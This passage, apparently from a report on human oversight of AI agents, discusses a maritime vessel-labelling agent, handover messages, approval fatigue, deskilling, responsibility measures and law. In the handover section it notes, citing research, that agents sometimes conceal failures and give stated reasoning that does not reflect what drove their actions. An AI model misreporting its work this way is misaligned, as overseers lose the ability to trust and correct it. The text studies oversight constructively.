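*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that possibility. It describes trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 5.5% of cases, they reached the right answer although neither the players nor the agents had it at first.

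The tournament suited teamwork because its writers aimed for questions on which people and AI could make up for each other's weaknesses. The players could also discuss each answer, and their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. The agents' confidence scores were close to useless for picking the right answer when people and AI disagreed, but explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped people abandon wrong answers.

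Agreement could also do harm. When one agent repeated the players' wrong answer, the players passed up a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. An operator could make the same mistake if the agent agrees with her about a disguised ship and she then dismisses a radio report that contradicts them.

These results suggest a simple check before designing a display. A commander can have the operator and the agent label the same vessels separately, then count the vessels that she labels correctly and the agent doesn't. If the agent labels 90% of the vessels correctly and she labels half of the rest correctly (invented figures), a team that always chose the better label would gain five percentage points over the agent alone. If she labels almost none of the rest correctly, no confidence display will make the team complementary unless working together gives them information neither had alone.

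### A trial for the maritime watch

If different people take part in each phase of the study Schulze and colleagues have planned, differences between the groups could look like an effect of the display. A trial to decide whether a navy should use the agent should therefore randomly assign operators to work alone, with the agent's recommendations, or with its recommendations and confidence, all over the same period. Both assisted groups need the same version of the agent. For the fourth comparison, the agent labels every vessel in the same scenarios by itself.

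The participants should be trained operators, because students may know too little to correct the agent. All groups first complete practice watches with feedback, which lets the third group learn what the scores mean. The measured watches have no feedback, and one includes disguised hostile ships that the agent is confidently wrong about. Testers compare the groups within each scenario.

The main outcome is the average loss per watch, based on the commander's penalties for each kind of wrong label and how long the label stands. Testers also report missed suspects, agreement with correct recommendations, error recovery, time per vessel and workload. For a random tenth of vessels, operators in every group enter a first label and their confidence in it. The assisted groups do this before seeing any advice, so testers can count how often operators correct a wrong label or abandon a right one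 after seeing it.

Such a trial needs about 63 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. In the coloured-dot experiment, people's final accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 6 to 10 points, so half of that would be a difference of three to five points. With a standard deviation of eight points, detecting a gain of 0.4 points would take more than 6,000 operators per group. The commander should decide before the trial how small a gain would still be worth having, and what would count as failure:

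| Comparison | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Team with confidence and team without | The 95% confidence interval excludes a worthwhile gain | Leave the score off the screen |
| Team with confidence and person alone | The team has the higher loss | Withdraw the recommendations |
| Team with confidence and agent alone | The team has the higher loss | Find out which right labels operators overruled, and change the display or the division of vessels |
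| Missed suspects | The team with confidence misses more than either other group of operators | Reject the display, even if the average loss fell |
| Error recovery | It is no higher with confidence than without | Don't count the operator as a stronger check on the agent |
| Disguised ships | Loss is higher with confidence than without | Hide the score when such a disguise is likely |

If an interval includes both no gain and a worthwhile one, the trial hasn't answered the question and needs more operators.

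The comparison with the agent working alone is the easiest to leave out, and it can change the conclusion. Suppose operators alone label 81% of vessels correctly, operators working with the agent label 86%, operators who also see the agent's confidence label 87%, and the agent alone labels 89% (invented figures). A supplier could truthfully advertise a six-point improvement over unaided operators, even though adding operators made the labels two points less accurate than the agent's own.

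## Prepare the person to take control

An operator who has watched the agent label vessels correctly for an hour may not be ready when it hands her one to label. She may have lost track of the ships or be out of practice at judging them. The designer can prepare her for both problems, but they develop differently and need different remedies.

### How a supervisor loses track

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. On the maritime watch, this could happen in five steps:

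1. The agent labels most vessels correctly, so the operator's checks rarely find anything.
2. She checks less often and less carefully, because people tend to handle routine decisions quickly and by habit.
3. She stops counting suspicious features herself. Counting used to teach her where each ship was and what it was doing, and now she sees only the labels.
4. Over weeks or months, she becomes slower and less accurate at judging vessels.
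5. The agent meets a vessel it can't judge and defers it. She has to switch from glancing to careful reasoning, which people find hard in the middle of a task, and her picture of the situation is several minutes old.

A self-monitoring agent makes the last step harder because it leaves the difficult vessels to the operator. Suppose, using invented figures, that 24 of the 30 vessels are easy and six are hard, and that an operator working alone correctly labels 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, or 90% overall. An agent with good self-assessment keeps the easy vessels and defers the hard ones, so she correctly labels 70% of the vessels she receives, or perhaps 55% if she has also lost track of the situation.

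That lowers the handover threshold from 85% to 50% when a wrong label has a loss of 100 and a handover has a loss of 5. Testers should therefore measure the operator's accuracy both at the start of a watch, when she is still alert, and after a long quiet period.

### Lessons from automated driving

Regulators have had to put numbers on this problem for cars. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without input from the driver, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions. The driver may be using the car's screen for something else. If the system meets roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it has to return control to her:

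| Time after the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | It shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, switches off other activities on its screens and keeps driving. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | It makes the warning stronger and includes a vibration. |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver hasn't taken over, it turns on the hazard lights and begins to stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². |
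| Standstill | It switches itself off, and the driver can't reactivate it until she restarts the engine. |

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it takes another nine seconds and 160 metres to stop, for a total of about 520 metres. For a foreseeable event such as a motorway exit, the system must make its demand early enough to stop the car before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping the car at once.

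During a takeover, the system can switch itself off when the driver is holding the steering wheel and is attentive. It may count her as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road, or if her head movements are mainly related to driving. These checks can confirm that she has begun to take over, but she may not yet have noticed a lorry approaching from behind. The time she takes to grip the wheel is therefore a poor measure of how long she needs to understand the traffic.

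Looking at the road may not be enough either. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object. The column uses it to illustrate that people often trust machines even when warned not to. A driver who sees the object but expects the car to brake could still pass both of the Regulation's checks by holding the wheel and watching the road.

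The Regulation reduces this danger by having the car handle imminent collisions. The car must brake as hard as necessary, may also swerve, and can delay the driver's takeover until the danger has passed. This avoids the situation Bainbridge described, because the driver doesn't have to prevent the collisions that leave the least time to react.

The car must also keep checking that she is available. It must have detected at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns her, and after at most 15 more seconds it demands that she take over. If she faints just after passing the check, the car could take 30 + 15 + 10 + 9 = 64 seconds to stop, even if it starts braking as early as the normal procedure allows. At 130 km/h, it would travel more than two kilometres in that time, which is acceptable only because it can still drive itself.

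These times come from the version that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, mentions no change to the warning period in its summary of a June 2025 supplement. Countries are still amending the Regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs reports a September 2026 proposal from the United Kingdom and Germany on safety management. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum also adopted two separate regulations on automated driving in June 2026. A manufacturer must therefore check which regulation and version apply to its car.

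The maritime agent could use a similar procedure. If a fog bank will reach the sensors in ten minutes, the agent should warn the operator now that deferrals are coming. Before deferring a vessel, it should check the operator's recent activity and alert a second person if she seems to be absent. But while a car can park if its driver doesn't respond, the agent has no label that is always a safe fallback. Leaving a vessel "uncertain" may be harmless in an empty sea but dangerous near a convoy, so the commander has to decide beforehand what should happen if nobody responds.

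Testers can measure the operator's readiness in a longer practice watch. The agent works for 40 minutes without deferring anything, then hands over a vessel. The testers record how long she takes to select it. In some runs, they freeze the screen ten seconds later and ask her why the agent deferred the vessel and what the vessel could reach next. If she selects it in two seconds but can't answer, she has taken control without being aware of the situation.

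### What a handover message should contain

*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) describes a handover message for agents on low-code platforms, which let people build software with little programming. A second program monitors the main agent and calls a person if the agent keeps repeating an action, takes unusually long or faces a task that seems too complex. The person receives the conversation log, the original request, any partial results and the current state of the task, along with a summary of what the agent was trying to do and why the monitor stepped in.

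In Xu's experiment, the agent succeeded in 388 of 512 runs (75.8%) without the monitor and 432 of 517 (83.6%) with it. Xu credits the monitor with turning potential failures into successes, but the monitor handed over only three runs, and only one of those succeeded. Even if that run would otherwise have failed, that handover accounts for just 0.2 of the 7.8 percentage points gained. The experiment doesn't show where the rest came from.

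The monitor also made the average run about 12 times longer, from 0.00001 to 0.00012 seconds. A language model can't respond that quickly, so the runs were presumably simulated, and the ratio is little help in estimating the delay in a real system. The design is a useful starting point, but Xu didn't test the message with users, so the results aren't evidence that it helps anyone take over.

The message also lacks a recommendation, a deadline and a statement of what will happen if nobody responds. An operator with other vessels to watch needs all three to decide what to do first. This invented message for vessel 23, whose transponder signal has disappeared, includes them:

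| Part | Text on the operator's screen |
|---|---|
| What happened | Vessel 23 stopped transmitting in minute five. It already has four suspicious features. |
| What the agent tried | Requested two new readings. Neither arrived. |
| Why it is unsure | The transponder may be off (suspect), or the shore receiver may have failed (uncertain). Confidence in "suspect": 55%. |
| What it recommends | Check the radio for a receiver fault. If there is none, label the vessel suspect. |
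| Time left | 90 seconds until the vessel is within five miles of the convoy. |
| If nobody responds | The vessel keeps the label "uncertain" with an "unresolved" flag, and the commander receives an alert. |

The whole message takes nearly 20 seconds to read at a normal speed of about four words a second, but the operator has eight seconds per vessel. So the screen should first show one line, "Vessel 23: transponder off or receiver fault? 90 seconds", and then the rest when she opens the message.

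Below that line, she could have three buttons: "switched off", "receiver fault" and "don't know". An "accept" button would show only that she had pressed something. Pressing "don't know" should alert the commander immediately, without waiting for the remaining time to run out.

Designers should take particular care if a language model writes the explanation of the agent's doubt. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports. The account of what happened and what the agent tried should therefore come from the surrounding software's own records. The screen should mark the explanation as the agent's interpretation, so the operator knows which parts of the message she may need to question.

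### Approvals, review and lost skill

Software developers who supervise coding agents already face many of these problems. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Most of the oversight they described was reviewing the code afterwards, which was difficult because they hadn't written it. One developer spent a long time trying to change a font size.

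After each correction, the developers felt they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts of the code too. To save time, they treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or relied on test results as proof that the code was right. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and agents have improved since 2025. The interviews show how oversight can weaken, but they don't measure how often it does.

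*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce work faster than people can review it. Repeated requests for approval can make people review work reflexively, and this can happen unnoticed, long before anything fails.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of plans, so they seem to look more closely at plans. But most individual actions are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that approval fatigue has stopped people from reading the requests.

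Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check had missed, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

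Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous commands at random. Testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if people let it run without interruption.

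In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This has some of the irony Bainbridge described, because the user, after making few decisions for a while, has to start judging individual actions just when they look most suspicious. A list of the blocked actions, with the reason for each, would be a good way to start the handover.

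Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They propose that developers and employers treat people's attention and skill as requirements of the system, and they sort their proposals into six groups. The applications to the maritime watch are invented:

| Group | Examples of their proposals | Possible use on the maritime watch |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | People record their own view before seeing the agent's. | The operator labels six vessels herself after each change, then compares her labels with the agent's. |
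| Decision design | People approve only actions that need judgment, and review related actions together. | She approves the purpose and limits of a drone flight instead of every turn. |
| Behavioural monitoring | Employers track review times and plant known errors. | Practice watches contain wrong labels for her to find. |
| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI. | She works one watch a month without the agent. |
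| Workload and scheduling | People take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts. | Another operator takes over after an hour. |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise and no incentive to approve everything. | Nobody judges her by how few labels she changes. |

Labelling six vessels by hand is probably the best of these ideas for the maritime team. At eight seconds per vessel, it takes 48 of the 240 seconds between changes. It keeps the operator in practice and familiar with part of the map, and it gives the team an independent check on the agent. The software should choose the six at random, since she would otherwise tend to pick familiar ships.

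Planted errors are harder to use well. Airports do something similar by projecting images of threats into X-ray scans of luggage. But on a live watch, a deliberately wrong label could mislead someone who acts on it, so the navy should plant errors only in practice. Ten errors also give only a rough measure. If the navy retrained operators who missed at least four, it would unnecessarily retrain about 12% of those whose true detection rate is 80% and fail to retrain about 17% of those whose true rate has fallen to 50%.

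Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Operators might then look harder for planted errors than for real ones.

The evidence for lasting skill loss is weaker than the evidence for lapses of attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of deskilling among doctors who used AI in colonoscopy, but it was observational and can't rule out other causes. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is only an indirect sign of lost skill. Experiments suggest that making people think before they accept advice can reduce overreliance, although users may dislike it. The paper is a position paper and doesn't test its proposals together.

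One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan that is under way. Anthropic's earlier usage figures partly support the objection, since experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. But learning when to interrupt over many sessions may not protect someone from fatigue at the end of a long one.

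If developers train the agent on people's approvals, careless approvals may also teach it to write confident, simple summaries that tired people accept. Cognitive Shadow would similarly learn from its own output if an operator accepted its labels without checking them, so its developers should record which labels the operator chose before seeing its recommendation.

### Surprises that aren't mistakes

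An alert operator can also intervene when she shouldn't. In the defence magazine War on the Rocks, a US Air Force test pilot describes testing uncrewed aircraft meant to accompany crewed fighters. Pilots usually treat unexpected behaviour by a machine as a malfunction. But an agent may find a good solution that nobody anticipated, and an operator who stops everything she doesn't understand will stop that too.

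Suppose an aircraft is patrolling a rectangular area and one corner becomes unavailable. A person would simply adjust the route, but the agent might cut across the area to cover more ground. The operator then has to judge whether the new route is a good solution or an error. The pilot says Air Force guidance doesn't teach her how to make that judgment, and proposes a manual for supervising agents on any aircraft. The manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent rather than for a person, express risks as probabilities, and account for how much attention the operator has to spare.

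The proposal is sensible, but judging each surprise on its merits takes time. In the pilot's own example from a live flight, the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot immediately ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. Experts were on call during that test, but an operator in combat wouldn't have them.

Comparing expected losses can help determine which surprises to allow. Suppose 90% of unexpected turns are right and stopping a right one causes a loss of 1 (the figures are invented), so stopping an unexpected turn has an expected loss of 0.9. If another aircraft is close and a wrong turn causes a loss of 50, letting the agent continue has an expected loss of 5, so the operator should intervene. In an empty sky, where a wrong turn causes a loss of only 2, continuing has an expected loss of 0.2, so she should leave the agent alone.

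The maritime operator needs this training more for the drone than for the labels. If the agent labels a vessel suspect when it has two suspicious features, it has broken the counting rule, and she should correct it. But an odd search route by the drone could be a mistake or a better way to find the vessel. Her practice watches should include good and bad surprises, and testers should record separately how many good ones she allows and how many bad ones she stops. If they scored only the bad ones, she could get a perfect score by recalling the drone every time it did something unexpected.

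## Match responsibility to control

Practice can make the operator better at taking over a vessel, but it doesn't determine whether she should answer for the result. A useful principle for designing teams of people and machines is that ability, authority, control and responsibility should match. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, which includes time and equipment as well as skill. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate these concepts to accountability and to the debate about meaningful human control.

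Each of these invented arrangements on the maritime watch breaks the principle:

| Arrangement | Mismatch | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The operator answers for every label. Ten deferrals arrive together, all due in 30 seconds. | Responsibility without ability: at eight seconds per vessel, she can judge three. | Cap the number of deferrals and send the rest to a second operator. |
| She answers for missed hostile ships. In fog she notices that the agent is overconfident, but only the commander may change its threshold. | Responsibility without authority | Let her raise the threshold for the rest of the watch, or make the commander answer for the labels above it. |
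| The commander lets the agent label rescue vessels alone, though nobody has tested it on disguised warships. | Authority without ability | Withdraw the permission until testers have tried such disguises. |

The principle sets only upper limits, so an arrangement in which nobody answers for anything would satisfy it. Suppose the supplier changes how the agent calculates its confidence, but the contract makes the navy bear every loss. The supplier then has the ability and the authority to affect thousands of labels, but no responsibility for them. A designer therefore also needs a rule that whoever makes a decision affecting the labels answers for it. This can include a decision to do nothing. If the operator notices that the agent has mislabelled a vessel and has time to correct the label but doesn't, she shares responsibility for it, even though the agent was assigned to label that vessel.

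### Measuring the person's share

An organisation can give somebody a duty without giving her much influence. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, call the duty *role responsibility* and the influence *causal responsibility*. They propose a measure of the influence:

causal responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action the team finally takes, and Y is everything the automation has measured, inferred and chosen. H is Shannon's entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before Y is known, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The score is 0 if Y fully determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of Y.

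In an invented case with only two labels, the agent recommends "suspect" for half the vessels and "harmless" for the other half. The operator makes the final decision and departs equally often from either recommendation. Both final labels are then equally likely, so H(Z) is one bit. If she follows the agent 95% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

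and her score is 0.29. Other rates of following give these scores:

| She follows the agent | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1 |

She changes 5% of the recommendations but scores 0.29 because rare changes add a lot of uncertainty to an otherwise predictable outcome. The score is not a percentage of blame or of labels.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon system that classifies targets while an operator has the final word on each one. They assumed she is perfectly rational, knows how good the system is and has some independent information. Her score fell below 0.2 when the system was more than twice as good as she was at telling targets from other objects (measured by d′), and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. It made no difference whether the system needed her approval or acted unless she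 vetoed it, but this result depends on the model leaving out time. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because her presence doesn't guarantee that she affects much.

The score rose again when the operator and the designers weighed errors very differently. In one case where the system was three times as good as the operator, her score rose from below 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. She had reason to distrust recommendations based on priorities that differed from her own. An operator who cares more than the supplier about sparing fishing boats may therefore contribute something even if the agent is better at recognising them.

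The measure has a serious weakness as a guide to blame because it counts unpredictability as influence. An operator who tosses a coin for every vessel scores 1, while one who carefully checks every recommendation and finds them all correct scores 0. An operator who always enters the opposite label scores 0 too. The measure also ignores how much each decision matters. The operator who changes 5% of the labels scores 0.29, even if those labels include every hostile ship and her changes may have saved the convoy.

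Douer and Meyer designed the measure to compare systems before use, by averaging over many possible events, so it can't determine who is to blame for one mislabelled vessel. It assumes that people's behaviour is stable over time, which would not hold if they got tired or learned. It also gives no separate share of responsibility to the commander who set the threshold or the developer who trained the agent.

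A navy also should not try to raise the score for its own sake. In an invented example, the agent labels 95% of vessels correctly, and the operator, who has no information of her own, overrules it at random. The final labels are 90.5% accurate if she follows the agent 95% of the time. If she follows it 70% of the time, her score triples to 0.88, but accuracy drops to 68%.

The measure is more useful as a warning sign. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) distinguishes the score a model predicts, the score people's actual behaviour produces, and the responsibility people feel. The navy could calculate the behavioural score from its records and ask operators how responsible they feel. An operator who scores 0.05 but feels responsible for every label may blame herself for errors she could hardly have prevented. If the navy's rules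 also hold her responsible for every label, they need to change.

### Moral crumple zones and meaningful control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such an operator a *moral crumple zone*. The Straits Times quotes her 2019 paper as saying that a person in this position "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the organisation and the technology at a person's expense.

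This can happen without anyone intending it. An investigator who looks for the last human decision before an accident will find the operator, who was the last person able to stop it. The newspaper's column mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Their approval is a safeguard if they have time to understand the code and can refuse without penalty, but otherwise it serves mostly to identify whom to blame.

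One objection is that the idea could excuse carelessness. An operator who ignores a clear warning and keeps reading a magazine isn't a crumple zone, even if the agent usually performs well. Elish's term also doesn't specify how little control a person must have before blaming her becomes unfair. The fit principle helps because an investigator can ask what the operator was able and permitted to do in the seconds available.

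Meaningful human control is the positive counterpart of the crumple zone. Boardman and Butcher's five conditions for it, such as enough time and understanding, concern the person who works with the system. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader theory with two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their moral responsibility for its effects.

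On this theory, the operator doesn't have to decide every label. If the commander understands the agent's error rates, sets its limits carefully and accepts responsibility for them, the team could be under meaningful human control even when the operator's score on Douer and Meyer's measure is zero. If the commander wanted to protect fishing crews but the agent treated every silent fishing boat as a threat, the agent would fail the tracking condition.

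The theory's breadth makes it hard to apply. A designer who understood the agent years ago but can't do anything about vessel 17 today could satisfy the tracing requirement. Douer and Meyer also point out that organisations interpret meaningful control in different and sometimes contradictory ways, and that designers lack measures for it. They think AI will outperform people at many military tasks, which would leave a choice between letting it work alone and limiting its development. Keeping a person in the loop of a capable system would be a compromise, but they think she may be there only to satisfy a regulation.

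That choice leaves out the control people exercise beforehand. A commander who forbids the agent to label ships near a hospital port influences its work without checking each label. But he has to foresee when the prohibition will matter, so somebody must still be able to stop the agent in situations he didn't foresee.

### Does "I am unsure" shift the blame?

A self-monitoring agent makes it harder to assign blame because it can warn the operator before it fails. If it displays "I am unsure about vessel 17" and the operator then enters the wrong label, the developer can argue that she knew the risk and made the decision.

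There is a good case for this argument. The warning gives the operator knowledge she would otherwise lack, and knowledge is part of the ability that responsibility requires. She can look more closely, listen to the radio or ask for help. We would normally blame a driver more for crossing a bridge if he had read a sign saying it was unsafe. Also, if courts treated every warning as an admission that the product was defective, developers might prefer agents that never express doubt, which would leave operators worse off.

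But the developer decides how often the agent warns, and warning too often does the developer little harm. In an invented example, the agent mislabels 50 of 1,000 vessels, and the operator has time to check 100. If more than 100 have warnings, she chooses among them at random. She corrects every mislabeled vessel she checks.

| | Selective warnings | Broad warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels with a warning | 100 | 600 |
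| Errors with a warning | 35 | 48 |
| Errors the operator corrects | 35 | 8 |
| Errors that remain | 15 | 42 |
| Remaining errors with a warning | 0 | 40 |

Broad warnings are less useful, because almost three times as many errors remain, but they protect the developer better. The developer can truthfully claim that the agent flagged 48 of its 50 errors, and there is a record that the operator received a warning about 40 of the remaining errors.

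So a warning shouldn't shift responsibility merely by existing. It can fairly make the operator responsible for her response if the agent's warnings pick out its errors well, this one arrived in time, and she had the information to do better and permission to act on it. "Two readings missing, check the radio" meets these conditions more easily than "AI can make mistakes". The commander is still responsible for choosing the threshold, and the developer for how well the agent performs and what customers learn about its limits.

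When an agent flags its doubtful labels, the absence of a flag also implies that a label needs less attention, and an operator with eight seconds per vessel has to rely on that. If the agent labels a disguised warship friendly at 95% confidence, she has a strong defence. The developer's defence depends on whether it tested the agent on such disguises and told the navy the results.

### What the law asks

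The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

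These articles come close to the fit principle, since they require that anyone who has to oversee the system have the ability and authority to do so. But neither sets a minimum time for a decision, so a deployer could appoint a trained operator with full authority and still give her only eight seconds to decide. The articles also don't determine who compensates the victims of an error.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a navy could ignore both articles, but a civilian coastguard would have to check whether its use counts as high-risk.

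The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Paul and colleagues). It doesn't set one level for every weapon or require a person to approve every shot. When the department released it, the official Michael Horowitz said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

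*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. An operator therefore can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that the software chose the target. By the fit principle, though, "appropriate care" should mean the care that her screen, training and time allow.

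In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised directive seems to have appeared by early October.

CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would matter to the maritime team because an agent that only labels vessels can look like an office tool, even though a missile crew may act on its labels.

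Military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the US military approved in April 2026. They envisage replacing systems in which humans initiate actions with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The document acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Douer and Meyer's results raise the question of how much influence that human has over those decisions.

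### A jury divides the fault

American courts have had to divide responsibility between a driver and the maker of a driver-assistance system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

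Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports that Tesla blamed the crash entirely on the distracted driver. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. The financial-research site Fintool reports that the driver, McGee, was found 67% responsible and testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, and they make up 82% of the total, so the total doesn't reflect the 33% share of fault. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the evidence more than supported it.

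Tesla has asked a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, to set the verdict aside, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash rather than a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting Tesla with insurance and technology groups (*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*). Angulo and Benavides's estate answer that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

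If the verdict stands, it will show that a jury can hold a careless user mostly, but not entirely, responsible. Another jury could divide the fault differently, and a navy operates under different laws than a carmaker, so the verdict won't provide a formula. The dispute over what McGee believed is still relevant to a naval team, because what the supplier promised and what the operator learned in training could help an inquiry judge whether her trust in the agent was reasonable.

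### When agents delegate to other agents

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when the agent passes part of its work to other software. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) is a Google DeepMind proposal for delegation between people and agents in any direction. It treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work.

Suppose the maritime agent asks a second company's agent to plan the drone's route, and that agent gets a weather forecast from a third company's agent. The forecast is wrong and the drone crashes. Under the proposal, each party is responsible for the whole task it accepted, including the parts it delegated. The navy would claim against the maritime agent's supplier, the supplier against the route planner, and the planner against the forecaster. Each agent passes on only the permissions the next one needs, so the forecaster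 never gets access to the drone. A permanent record shows who delegated what to whom.

If the chain is long, the navy may still find nobody who will pay. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose *liability firebreaks*, points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for renewed authority. They want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo. Launching the drone would need a firebreak, but a route that the planner can still change might not.

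An agent has no money of its own, so for it to "accept liability", a company, an insurer or a deposit must cover the damages. The proposal includes deposits and insurance, but money can't settle moral or criminal responsibility if the drone kills a fisherman. The other option, requesting authority from the operator, could also recreate the crumple zone, because the request may arrive while she has five other vessels to judge. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a chain merely to absorb liability. They recommend letting routine work proceed smoothly and requiring people to give a justification or take a manual step only when uncertainty or the stakes are high. They haven't tested the framework, so nobody knows whether these requirements would make people think more carefully.

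They say that a delegation contract should protect whoever receives a task as rigorously as whoever assigns it, which applies directly to deferrals. When the agent defers vessel 17, it is delegating to the operator, so she should be able to refuse the vessel if she has no time for it. Her refusal should send the vessel to someone else, and she shouldn't become responsible for it merely because a message appeared on her screen.

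### A responsibility record

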